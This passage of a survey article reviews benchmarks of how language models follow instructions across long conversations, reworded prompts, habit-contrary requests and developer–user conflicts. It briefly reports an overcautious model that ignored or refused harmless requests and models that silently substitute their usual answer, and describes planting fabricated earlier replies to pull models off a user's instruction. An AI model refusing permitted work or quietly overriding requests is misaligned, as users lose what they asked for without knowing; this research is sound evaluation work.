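Truncation could explain some of the decline. When a conversation became too long for a model's input, Canaverde and colleagues dropped the oldest part, which could include the constraint. Truncation can't explain the fall in the random mixture, where the user had stated every active constraint within the previous 15 turns.

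When the user replaced the constraint with a new one, average accuracy returned to its first-turn level, even at turn 41, and then fell again, often faster than it had the first time. So a long history has little effect on how well models follow a new instruction at first. The decline seems to build up over the turns after the user gives it.

### Why the tests disagree about length

| | *ComplexIF* | EvolIF | SEQUOR |
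|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the earlier replies | A strong model | The tested model | The tested model |
| Replies scored | The last | All | All |
| Length | 4 to 10 turns | 8 to 19 turns on average | 50 turns |
| Effect of length | None detected | Unclear | Accuracy falls |

The results of ComplexIF and SEQUOR may not conflict. If SEQUOR's 26% decline were spread evenly over the conversation, six more turns would lower the score by only about 3%, which is close to the smallest effect ComplexIF could have detected. ComplexIF also has to compare different tasks to measure the effect of length, while SEQUOR tracks the same constraint through one conversation, which makes small changes easier to detect.

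Results from *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) fit this explanation. Across seven models, average success barely changed between turn 3 (90.9%) and turn 12 (90.0%). In a follow-up with six models, success fell from 94.4% at turn 12 to 90.3% at turn 50, but that difference is only three replies out of 72.

Who wrote the earlier replies could matter as much as the number of turns. In ComplexIF's poem task, the earlier replies all follow the rules, so a tested model has examples to imitate even if it overlooks the original instruction. In SEQUOR, once a model breaks a rule, its non-compliant reply stays in the history, and the model may imitate it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites experiments in which Huang and colleagues removed or condensed earlier replies and found that such replies can carry errors forward. Those experiments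 included maths tasks, so they don't prove that the same happens with formatting rules. Running SEQUOR's conversations with compliant replies from another model would be a direct test.

ComplexIF's solvability filter may also hide an effect of conversation length. If rules are harder to follow in long conversations, the strong model will fail more of the long tasks, and the filter will remove them. The long conversations that remain will then be unusually easy. ComplexIF balanced the number of tasks at each length afterwards, but this doesn't restore the difficult ones.

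The number of turns is also a crude measure of length, because ten turns of code can contain more text than 50 turns of chat. A limit measured in turns therefore won't transfer from one use to another. In *FronTalk* (2026), where users build websites by conversing with a model, the history can easily exceed 100,000 tokens. Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well in early turns and much worse in later ones, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the long history relatively well.

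Older models may have declined sooner. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds of conversation. But *TurnWise* (2026) found that even GPT-5 Chat, a newer model, did worse in multi-turn conversations than its single-turn performance would suggest.

Much of this decline may not be due to forgetting. When a model broke a rule, Zhu and Yuan went back to the same point in a copy of the conversation and asked it to state the rule, which it could do in 70 of 79 cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro accounted for 47 of the 79 failures and came last of the seven models, although it leads ComplexIF's program-checked tasks. This is weak evidence against Gemini, because each model faced only 125 test items and the paper's tables give inconsistent category scores for some models. The recall result is more convincing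 because the other models could also state the rule in 27 of their 32 failures.

Zhu and Yuan also tried putting a reminder of the rule before the reply, which recovered 62% of the lost compliance. But when the user had changed the rule and the reminder still contained the old version, the models obeyed the old version 74% of the time.

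## Consistency when a prompt is reworded or repeated

Most benchmarks score one response to one wording of each prompt, so two very different models could both score 90%. Model A passes 90% of the prompts every time and always fails the rest. Model B has a 90% chance of passing any prompt on any attempt. If a user sends each prompt ten times, Model A passes all ten attempts on 90% of the prompts, but Model B does so on only about 35% ($0.9^{10}$).

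Chatbots usually choose each token with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Answers also vary when people word the same request differently or change a detail, such as asking for 450 words instead of 400. A model may be consistent when a prompt is repeated but inconsistent when it is reworded, so researchers measure the two separately.

### Repeating the same prompt

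The usual measure for repeats is pass^*k*, the share of prompts on which all *k* attempts succeed. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* reports it for ten attempts at each IFEval prompt at temperature 1, which makes the choice of tokens fairly random. Llama 3.3 70B passed 92.1% of prompts in a single run at temperature 0, and 85.6% on all ten attempts at temperature 1. If every attempt at every prompt had an independent 92.1% chance of success, the model would pass only about 44% of prompts all ten times, so it mostly fails the same prompts repeatedly. Qwen2.5-7B was less consistent, falling from 73.0% to 53.0%.

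Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the variation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same agent tasks five times each, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. Outcomes still differed between runs, which they attribute to causes such as rounding errors and changes in server load. If a model succeeds on a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

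$$(2p-1)^2$$

Five successes out of five score 1 for consistency, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, so a model can be consistent by this measure without following instructions. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

### How IFEval++ varies the prompts

IFEval++, the benchmark in *Revisiting the Reliability*, adds nine "cousin prompts" to each of IFEval's 541 prompts, three from each of these methods:

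| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Original | Write a blog post about sleeping well, with at least 400 words. |
| Rephrasing | Write a blog-style article on how to sleep well; it should be at least 400 words long. |
| Added distractor | The original, plus a request for a blank line between paragraphs |
| Changed detail | The original, but with "around 450 words" |

The verifier checks only the original constraint, not the distractor. Some constraints, such as replying in JSON, have no number to change, so the third method changes the task instead.

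A language model writes the variants, and GPT-5-mini, given the verifier's code, checks each one. In a trial with 3,000 deliberately flawed prompts, it caught 2,997. The process repeats until every original prompt has nine variants that pass.

The benchmark's score, reliable@*k*, is all-or-nothing across a group of related prompts. If $v(y_j)$ is 1 when the response to prompt *j* meets every constraint and 0 otherwise, then for one group

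$$\text{reliable@}k=\prod_{j=1}^{k}v(y_j)$$

The published figure is the average over groups. Here is an invented example with one variant of each kind:

| Request | Original | Rephrased | Distractor | Changed detail | reliable@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post with a minimum length | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riddle in capitals | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Limerick without commas | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
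| Answer in JSON | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The model passes 75% of the original prompts and 83% of the variants, but its reliable@4 is only 25%. A large drop from the original score to reliable@4 therefore doesn't show that the variants are harder. Reliable@4 also can't exceed the original score, because each group includes the original prompt.

### How far each family falls

The paper tested 46 models at temperature 0. This table gives the most and least reliable model from each family, with the IFEval score followed by reliable@10.

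| Family | Most reliable | Scores | Least reliable | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | 95.9% → 78.4% | GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | 61.6% → 27.9% |
| Gemini | 2.5 Pro | 93.3% → 71.9% | 2.5 Flash-Lite | 88.0% → 62.7% |
| Llama | 3.3 70B | 92.1% → 71.0% | 3.1 8B | 75.8% → 41.4% |
| DeepSeek | V3.1 | 90.6% → 63.4% | R1 | 83.4% → 53.0% |
| Qwen | Qwen3-Next 80B (thinking) | 91.3% → 63.2% | Qwen3-0.6B | 58.0% → 22.2% |
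| Kimi | K2 | 91.3% → 63.0% | only one tested | |
| GLM | 4.5 | 86.9% → 61.7% | 4.5 Air | 87.4% → 56.7% |
| Gemma | 3 27B | 84.3% → 61.6% | 3 12B | 84.3% → 59.5% |

GPT-5 loses 18% of its original score, and Qwen3-0.6B loses 62%. Models with nearly the same IFEval score can also differ widely. Gemma 3 27B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b are 0.4 points apart on IFEval, but Gemma leads by 14.8 points on reliable@10.

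Rephrasing accounts for little of the fall in the strongest models. Llama 3.3 70B passes 88.9% of groups that contain the original and three rephrasings, compared with 80.0% for three distractors and 80.6% for three changed details. Weaker models have more trouble with wording alone, and Qwen3-0.6B drops from 58.0% to 41.4% with three rephrasings. *RAIN-Merging* (2026), which presents a method for improving reasoning models, also found that a reasoning model without the method did notably worse on paraphrases of 200 IFEval prompts. That comparison used average scores, which, unlike group pass rates, don't fall just because there are more chances to fail.

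Consistency also depends on the type of constraint. On average, six models met title constraints in 99.1% of individual prompts and 96.0% of complete groups of ten. They met the constraint to write entirely in capitals in 79.7% of individual prompts and 38.7% of complete groups.

### A wording audit

Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, changed nothing except the sentence that states the constraint. They wrote 100 short requests, such as naming the largest planet, each with a required length of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. Thirteen models answered every version three times, and the same program counted the words. These are results for seven of the models, with an average for eleven:

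| Model | "Answer using exactly N words" | "Your answer should have no length other than N words" | "Avoid using any number of words other than N" | "Use no word count except N" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.7% | 67.0% | 78.3% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 62.3% | 42.7% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.3% | 54.3% | 40.0% | 41.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.7% | 36.0% | 4.0% | 7.7% |
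| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52.7% | 32.7% | 39.0% | 31.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 37.0% | 20.3% | 4.7% | 1.7% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 27.0% | 21.0% | 12.3% | 4.7% |
| Average of eleven | 49.2% | 36.9% | 27.9% | 18.7% |

The average excludes two Gemini models, which wrote about three words whatever length the prompt required. Zhan and colleagues couldn't rule out a fault in their software for extracting Gemini's answers. The absolute scores may also understate what these models can do, because the test capped outputs at 120 tokens and ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning turned off.

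Negative wording doesn't always lower scores. In an earlier run, "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words" scored 50.1%, about the same as the plain instruction. A positive rewording can also lower scores. Nine models averaged 54.9% with the plain instruction but 36.7% with "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N". Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 80.7% to 35.7% with that wording, although it had no trouble with the clumsier "avoid" version.

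Zhan and colleagues then tried a plain instruction, a prohibition and an "avoid" version of three other constraints:

| Constraint | Models | Plain | Prohibition | "Avoid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact word count | 11 | 49.5% | 39.0% | 28.9% |
| A keyword exactly once | 6 | 77.4% | 55.3% | 44.3% |
| Between 8 and 12 words | 6 | 89.4% | 85.8% | 80.6% |
| Valid JSON and nothing else | 6 | 13.1% | 16.1% | 20.6% |

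The keyword average combines very different results from individual models. With the "avoid" version, GPT-4o mini fell from 70.3% to 9.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 88.0% to 91.0%. In most of the additional failures, the response left the keyword out entirely, so some models may have read the instruction as a ban on the word.

GPT-4o mini accounts for nearly all of the improvement on JSON, which the paper presents as a case where "avoid" wording helps. Its score rose from 7.0% to 55.0%, while DeepSeek Chat got worse and Claude Haiku and Sonnet scored zero with every wording.

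### Instability or a different task

A reworded prompt might mean something different, and then failing it wouldn't show inconsistency. To check this, Zhan and colleagues asked five people whether six of the exact-count wordings required exactly N words. All five said yes at every length for both the plain instruction and "no length other than N words", yet models did 12.2 points worse on the second. Two of the 20 judgments for "Use no word count except N" were "no", so a little of its larger drop may come from ambiguity. Nobody ran the same check on the keyword or JSON wordings.

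Chance doesn't explain the audit's main result. Zhan and colleagues ran the plain instruction twice with the same eleven models, and the averages were 49.5% and 49.2%. Scores for individual models can vary more. DeepSeek Chat scored 36.3%, 34.0% and 49.3% on that instruction in three separate experiments, perhaps because DeepSeek had updated the model offered under that name.

Some of the fall in reliable@10 reflects harder prompts, because some IFEval++ variants tighten or add requirements. "Around 450 words" is a narrower target than "at least 400", and a distractor adds a constraint. If two wordings require exactly the same thing, the task itself can't be harder, since any response that satisfies one also satisfies the other.

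A pilot experiment for IFEval++ varied the word limit in 48 prompts in steps of ten, which avoids this problem when the limit is raised. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts, which is clear evidence of instability because any response that met the old limit would also have met the new one.

Most of the variants also seem to be within the models' ability. Qwen3-4B's reliable@10 was 52.1% with one attempt at each prompt, but with three attempts and a verifier to select a passing one, it exceeded Llama 3.3 70B's single-attempt score of 71.0%. Randomness is unlikely to explain the whole drop across variants, because Llama lost 21.1 points over ten related prompts but only 6.5 over ten repeats of the same prompt.

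Faulty variants could still lower the scores. If 1% of variants were impossible to satisfy and were spread randomly across groups, about 9% of groups would contain at least one ($1-0.99^9$), and every model would fail those groups. The checker's near-perfect record comes from tests on errors that a model planted on purpose, which may be easier to spot than accidental ones.

Scoring can also make models appear unstable. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on ordinary question-answering benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. On one set of science questions, the average correlation between model rankings under different templates was 0.30 with conventional automatic scoring and 0.92 with a judge that recognised correct answers in any form. Hua, Tang and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation.

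This objection is weaker for instruction-following, where tests often measure the form of the answer. A judge can reasonably accept "Paris" in place of "B", but not six words in place of five. The objection applies more to the JSON test, where a response could fail because the model put correct JSON inside a code block.

Even with fair scoring, individual answers in Hua and colleagues' study were less stable than the average scores. When people marked the answers to 300 questions, only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 prompt templates. When the wording changes, a model can gain as many correct answers as it loses, which leaves its average unchanged but lowers reliable@*k*.

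### What consistency adds to a comparison of families

Consistency scores can separate models more clearly than ordinary scores do. GPT-5 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.6 points on IFEval and by 6.5 on reliable@10. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tests models on repeats and close variants of questions that are easy for people. It measures how reliably a model handles simple tasks, rather than whether it can solve a hard one at least once in several tries. Models from several providers failed some of the questions.

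Consistency scores also show which rankings depend on a particular wording. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the plain instruction with "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of the model pairs that could be ranked under both wordings swapped places. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first to fifth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took the lead. A small lead on a benchmark with fixed templates may therefore reflect the templates more than the models.

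Models in the same family don't seem to share a sensitivity to particular wordings. The instruction beginning "Avoid using any number of words" lowered Claude Opus 4.8's score by about 2 points and Claude Haiku 4.5's by about 50. The best and worst Qwen models also differ by 41 points on reliable@10, compared with 17 points between the best models of the eight families.

Neither study shows whether Claude is more consistent than Gemini, because IFEval++ included no Claude models and the wording audit had no usable Gemini results. Rabanser and colleagues tested both, along with OpenAI's models, and found the three companies' models similarly reliable overall. Sensitivity to paraphrasing varied substantially between individual models. However, they measured this sensitivity by dividing accuracy on five paraphrases of each task by accuracy on the original wording, so a model that passed different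 tasks under each wording could still get a perfect score.

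## Instructions that go against trained habits

Following an instruction to pick a wrong option in a multiple-choice question takes little skill, but it goes against habit because the model's training mostly rewarded right answers.

Researchers test these habits in two ways. Some ask the model for something that training discouraged, such as a wrong answer or a spelling mistake. Others fill the conversation with earlier replies that break the instruction, to see whether the model continues the pattern.

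### Working out the failure rate

The full name of Farajidizaji and Raina's failure rate is the Instruction-Following Failure Rate. It leaves out any question that the model gets wrong under the ordinary instruction, as in this invented example:

| Question | Right option | "Choose the correct option" | "Choose an incorrect option" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | Failure |
| 2 | D | D | A | Compliance |
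| 3 | A | A | A | Failure |
| 4 | C | C | C | Failure |
| 5 | B | D | B | Left out |
| 6 | A | C | D | Left out |

The model repeats three of its four initially correct answers, so its failure rate is 75%. Counting every right answer in the fourth column would give 4/6, or 67%, but that includes question 5, where the model apparently treated D as correct and so may have chosen B to comply with the instruction.

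Failure rates from different tasks aren't directly comparable. A model that guessed at random would have a failure rate of 25% with four options and 50% with two, but close to zero if the instruction was to double a number.

### Qwen3.5 at five sizes

Farajidizaji and Raina tested five sizes of Qwen3.5 on three tasks, with three datasets for each. The contrary instructions were to choose an incorrect option, to give the opposite of a text's sentiment (positive or negative), and to return twice the answer to an arithmetic problem. These are the failure rates for six of the nine datasets, averaged over three wordings of each instruction:

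| Dataset | Contrary instruction | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 9B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE-Middle | Incorrect option | 95.7% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 25.1% | 4.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | Incorrect option | 79.8% | 92.1% | 36.1% | 20.1% | 0.5% |
| Multi-class Sentiment | Opposite sentiment | 95.7% | 89.8% | 29.5% | 20.0% | 2.7% |
| FinancialPhraseBank | Opposite sentiment | 97.7% | 94.1% | 32.5% | 57.3% | 2.4% |
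| MAWPS | Twice the answer | 60.8% | 24.2% | 25.2% | 4.2% | 5.6% |
| MultiArith | Twice the answer | 60.7% | 21.5% | 19.9% | 5.2% | 17.7% |

The largest model usually overrides the habit and the smallest usually doesn't, even where the ordinary task is easy for both. On FinancialPhraseBank, for example, the smallest model identified the true sentiment 93.4% of the time.

MultiArith is an exception. The 27B model solved more of its problems than the 9B model (97.0% against 78.3%) but reverted to the ordinary answer more often, about 31 times against 7. The dataset has only 180 problems, and the 27B model's reversion rate varied a lot between wordings (standard deviation 8.8 points). On the other two arithmetic datasets, the 27B model reverted 5.6% and 1.4% of the time, so the MultiArith result probably isn't a general reversal.

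The 9B model's average failure rate of 57.3% on FinancialPhraseBank is a bigger departure from the trend, and it comes from differences in how the instruction was worded. The standard deviation across the three wordings was 47.5 points. With that average, such a wide spread is possible only if one wording had a failure rate of about 6% or less and the other two had rates above 65%. The model could therefore reverse the labels almost perfectly with one of the three wordings, but not with the others.

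All these results come from one model family, and the scoring restricted how the models could answer. For multiple choice and sentiment, Farajidizaji and Raina took as the model's answer whichever permitted letter or label it scored highest as a first token. A model that would have begun with an objection was therefore still counted as choosing an option. They also turned off reasoning, so the model had to find the right answer and avoid it in a single step. Small models may be worse at combining the two, in which case the failure rate reflects limited ability as well as habit.

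### Inverse IFEval

For a comparison across families, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse IFEval*, listed conventions that annotators follow when they write training examples, then reversed them. The benchmark has 1,012 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, of eight types:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Question correction | A sum whose right answer is missing from the options |
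| Intentional flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence, two in the second and three in the third |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs |
| Deliberately incorrect answers | Answer ten easy questions, but get only five right |
| Misleading familiarity | Two people run to the end of a 400-metre path at different speeds. How far does each run? |
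| Changes within the prompt | A series of questions, with all but the last withdrawn |
| Counterfactual answering | Use only this passage, which credits a Sherlock Holmes novel to H. G. Wells |

Judges score the responses, with a different judge and prompt for some types. Zhang and colleagues report that this raised the judges' accuracy from 88% to 98%. These are English scores for ten of the 22 models in the main results:

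| Model | All types | Deliberately incorrect answers | Question correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (high effort) | 75.7% | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| o3-mini | 74.7% | 93.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 73.7% | 75.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.6% | 86.0% | 53.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus (reasoning) | 67.2% | 90.3% | 29.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 32.6% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 54.2% | 58.4% | 5.9% |
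| DeepSeek-R1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 18.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 46.4% | 25.1% | 40.7% |
| Qwen3 235B (non-reasoning) | 40.3% | 21.9% | 34.8% |

The paper's separate scores for code comments and formatting are hard to use because the paper seems to have swapped the two labels somewhere. The separate scores are consistent with the overall scores only if the question counts given for the two types are switched.

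Zhang and colleagues also compared the ranks of 15 models on IFEval and Inverse IFEval. Five dropped:

| Model | Rank on IFEval | Rank on Inverse IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B (non-reasoning) | 5 | 13 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 4 | 9 |
| Kimi K2 | 8 | 12 |
| Claude 4 Opus (non-reasoning) | 7 | 10 |
| o4-mini | 3 | 5 |

The first of these models ranks 15th on Inverse IFEval in the paper's text but 13th in its chart. Zhang and colleagues emphasise that models that don't reason before answering fell in the rankings, and three of the five are models of this kind. GPT-OSS 120B does reason, and it struggled mostly with instructions to give deliberately incorrect answers. It scored 32.6% on these in English and 13.6% in Chinese, but at least 59% on every other type of instruction in both languages.

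Reasoning doesn't help with every task. The reasoning version of Qwen3 235B did much better than the non-reasoning version overall, but much worse at question correction, in both languages. Claude 4 Opus shows how this can happen. Given a problem about the weight of a cup, it worked out the right answer, 75 grams, and noticed that this wasn't among the options. It then chose 45 grams as "a reasonable middle value".

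Inverse IFEval doesn't control for ability, so some failures aren't caused by habit. When Claude 4 Opus was asked to write a sentence with three typos, it made four. A habit of correct spelling would produce too few typos, so this looks like a counting error. The question about the runners tests whether the model reads a familiar-looking problem carefully, not whether it follows an unusual instruction.

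In a further experiment, Zhang and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and kept the best. Four of five models then approached or passed 90%, so they can do most of the tasks at least occasionally. But a single lucky response in 32 is enough for a high score, so the result doesn't show that the models could comply reliably.

ByteDance's *Seed2.0*, a page about the company's own models, gives newer scores. Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.9%, Gemini 3 Pro 79.6%, Seed2.0 Pro 78.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 72.4% and GPT-5.2 72.3%. ByteDance researchers helped create the benchmark, so the Seed score warrants more caution than Gemini's lead of at least seven points over Claude and GPT.

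### Measuring each model's own habits

An instruction to avoid bullet points goes against a model's habits only if the model would otherwise have used them. Inverse IFEval assumes that models share the same habits, whereas *ReFormBench* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures each model's habits separately. It had each model answer 910 questions with no formatting instructions and recorded which of 66 features, such as headings or a closing invitation, appeared in the answers. It then gave every model the same 5,000 prompts about those questions, each with three formatting constraints. A constraint requires a correction if it forbids a feature of the model's original answer or demands one that the answer lacked.

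A correction counts as successful only if the model makes it in every prompt that calls for it. If a model normally answers a question with bullet points, and three prompts about that question forbid them, avoiding them in only two counts as a failure. The final score averages the success rates for single corrections, pairs and sets of three.

Kimi K3 scored highest of the ten models, at 64.7%, and the lowest score was 34.0%. Kimi succeeded on 80.2% of single corrections, 63.9% of pairs and 50.0% of sets of three. If success on each correction were independent, the single rate would give about 64% for pairs and 52% for sets of three. The measured rates are close to these, so the corrections don't seem to interfere with each other much, although each level covers a different selection of corrections.

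Models can also rank differently on corrections than on meeting all three constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro met all three slightly more often than Qwen3.6 27B (66.4% against 65.5%) but scored lower on corrections (44.8% against 47.8%). Each model has its own corrections to make, and DeepSeek's may have been harder, so its lower score doesn't necessarily mean that its habits are stronger.

### When earlier replies contradict the instruction

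Language models learn to continue patterns before they learn to follow instructions. *Do as I Say, Not as I Do* (Camassa and Shiller, 2026) tests models when the two conflict. For example, the user tells the model to answer every question with "USA" and then asks a series of factual questions. The researchers write the model's first replies, all of them "EU". The model then answers a new question on its own.

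The experiment used twelve different numbers of planted replies, from 1 to 50, with 35 sets of questions for each. Five instructions required a fixed phrase, and eight set a task, such as translating each question into Russian when the planted replies are in French. The table shows nine of the 13 models, none of which reasoned before answering. The "switch point" is the number of planted replies at which average compliance first fell to 50% or below.

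| Model | Fixed phrase: compliance | Switch point | Task: compliance | Switch point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% | none | 70% | 22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 50 | 57% | 16 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 16 | 67% | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41% | 8 | 62% | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 13% | 2 | 54% | 11 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11% | 2 | 22% | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% | 1 | 57% | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 1 | 19% | 2 |
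| Qwen3 235B | 1% | 1 | 32% | 6 |

For four of the 13 models, a single contrary reply reduced compliance with fixed phrases to 50% or less. The averages give extra weight to short conversations, because half of the twelve lengths had eight planted replies or fewer.

General ability doesn't explain the ranking. Llama 3.3 is much older than several models it beat, and Camassa and Shiller could only suggest reasons, such as Meta's training or the way Llama's input marks who is speaking. Compliance with fixed phrases had no significant correlation with IFBench scores. Compliance with tasks had a correlation of 0.55, just short of significance with 13 models.

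These results fit the idea that models in SEQUOR, Canaverde and colleagues' test of long conversations, were copying their own earlier mistakes. But the replies in SEQUOR varied from turn to turn, so the results for tasks are more relevant to it than those for fixed phrases.

Camassa and Shiller conclude that varied replies are the main reason most models did better on tasks. They tested this with three models. GPT-5.2 complied 17% of the time when told to classify each question with a single word, and 79% to 94% of the time when told to write a few sentences about a random animal or place, whatever the question. Gemma 3 27B showed the same pattern, but Llama 3.3 showed the opposite, complying 93% of the time on classification and 51% to 73% of the time on random facts. They say Llama scored too close to the maximum to show a difference, but 51% is not close to the maximum.

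A contrary pattern can be short. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) describes an experiment in which a rule redefines a word and a single sentence then uses it. The models' behaviour depended on how the sentence related to the rule.

### What the phrase says, and what reasoning changes

Some of the fixed phrases also tested habits from training. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 87% of the time when the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" or "The earth is round" and the planted replies said the reverse. When the instruction and the planted replies were swapped, it complied 6% of the time. Its average over all five phrases was 49%, which implies about 60% for the neutral choice between "USA" and "EU". Its training seems to have helped it resist the planted pattern when the instruction matched its habits, and pushed it towards the pattern when the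 planted replies matched them.

The same gap was 28 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 for GPT-5.2, but no more than 11 for any other model. The gap also varied across formats. When models had to work a liking or dislike of helpfulness into longer answers, it almost disappeared for Opus, while Kimi K2 followed the instruction to express dislike 51 points more often than the instruction to express liking.

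Camassa and Shiller tested two models with and without reasoning before answering, and both scored much higher with it. GPT-5.2's score rose from 17% to 64% on fixed phrases and from 57% to 92% on tasks, though the paper's main results give 10%, not 17%, for fixed phrases without reasoning. Hermes 4 70B's score rose from 2% to 68% on fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% on tasks.

The remaining failures had different causes. In one case, Hermes noticed that the user had asked for Russian, but inferred from 43 French replies that the user must have meant French. In another, it concluded that it should answer "USA" from then on, but answered "EU". These two failures would fall into different categories in Kariyappa and Suh's scheme.

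Models can mispredict whether they will follow an instruction, so their compliance has to be tested directly. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would follow the instruction 14% of the time but followed it 93% of the time. Asking for a prediction can also change the behaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance with fixed phrases fell from 41% to 14% when it had to make a prediction first, while GPT-5.2's rose from 10% to 33%.

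### When resistance is reasonable

Zhang and colleagues compare their instructions to the puzzles in an IQ test, which people rarely meet in daily life but can still measure something general. They don't claim that the instructions are useful in themselves, so the comparison justifies using them only if the scores predict how models handle the unusual requests that people really make.

It also leaves open which response is best. Inverse IFEval gives credit for wrong answers when the user asks for them, but also for refusing to choose from a list of wrong options. A model can do both, as o3-mini's high scores show. Users who ask for a wrong answer know that it will be wrong, but leaving the right answer off a list is probably a mistake.

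Examples that contradict an instruction are harder to interpret, because people often use examples to show a model what they want. A user who asked for Russian but accepted 43 French replies without complaint may well be happy with French, so Hermes's reasoning was not absurd.

Camassa and Shiller tried removing the ambiguity by telling six models that the earlier replies were planted and would stop at some point. Gemma 3 12B's compliance on the "USA" instruction rose from 14% to 54%, so it may have been misreading the situation. Gemini 2.5 Flash's compliance rose only from 7% to 11%, so ambiguity doesn't explain its low compliance well. Llama 3.3's compliance fell from 100% to 52%. The paper attributes this to noise, but noise is unlikely to cause so large a drop, even with only 15 trials at each length. The explanation given to the models mentions the contrary answer, which may have made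 Llama more likely to give it.

Developers may also want some resistance. A model that hesitates to say that the earth is flat could be showing a habit they intended to teach. If it objects openly, the user can explain that the sentence is for a play, or use another model. But if it silently gives its usual answer, the user may not notice, and software that depends on the requested answer will receive the wrong one. The fixed-phrase test gives no credit for an open objection, and Farajidizaji and Raina's multiple-choice scoring can't record one. Counting objections as a separate outcome would show how much of the measured resistance is silent.

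## Conflicts between the developer's and the user's instructions

Suppose a developer's system prompt requires a model to reply only in JSON because other software will read the output, and a user then asks for an explanation in plain English. No response can follow both instructions, so scoring this conflict requires a rule about whose instruction should take priority.

### The intended order of priority

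Most tests use an order of priority that Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). They argued that models often gave text from users and third parties the same weight as the developer's instructions. In their ranking, the system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank the output of tools, such as web pages that a search returns.

A model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. If the system prompt sets up a car salesman bot, the bot should follow a user's request to speak Spanish, but not a request to become a gardening helper. It should ignore an incompatible instruction where it can, and refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

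Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to behave this way. To teach it to follow compatible instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in Spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces at different priority levels, and trained the model to respond as it would to the whole request. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-priority one. The trained model sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

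OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, has a longer list of levels:

| Level | Where the instructions come from |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec, mostly prohibitions |
| System | OpenAI's own messages, and rules it can vary between products |
| Developer | Whoever builds an application on the model |
| User | Whoever uses the application |
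| Guideline | Defaults that context can override, such as not swearing |
| No authority | Tool results, quoted text and the model's earlier replies |

If two instructions at the same level conflict, the model should follow the one in the later message. A higher-ranked instruction can give authority to text that has none, for example when a user asks the model to follow the steps in a file. A model's earlier replies have no authority, so the planted replies in Camassa and Shiller's test should not have outweighed the user's instruction. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own instructions, but most studies call the developer's instructions the system prompt.

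OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, and its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mention no change to this order. OpenAI's models don't always follow it. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that training can lag behind the document, can accidentally teach conflicting behaviour, and can never cover every situation. Other developers may train their models to follow different rules, so a low score for one of their models shows a departure from OpenAI's order, but not necessarily from the order its developer intended.

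### Why a compliance rate can mislead

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible constraints, such as bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and JSON or plain English. Programs checked every response. Each pair appeared under four conditions:

| Condition | System prompt | User's message |
|---|---|---|
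| A | "Use JSON" | The task |
| B | None | "Use JSON" and the task |
| C | "Use JSON" | "Use plain English" and the task |
| D | None | Both instructions and the task |

Conditions A and B test whether the models can follow a single instruction, and all eight complied at least 94% of the time. In condition C, they followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of responses. Inability to meet the constraints can't explain that spread. A general preference for plain English over JSON can't explain it either, because Balp-Straffon and colleagues also ran every pair with the constraints swapped.

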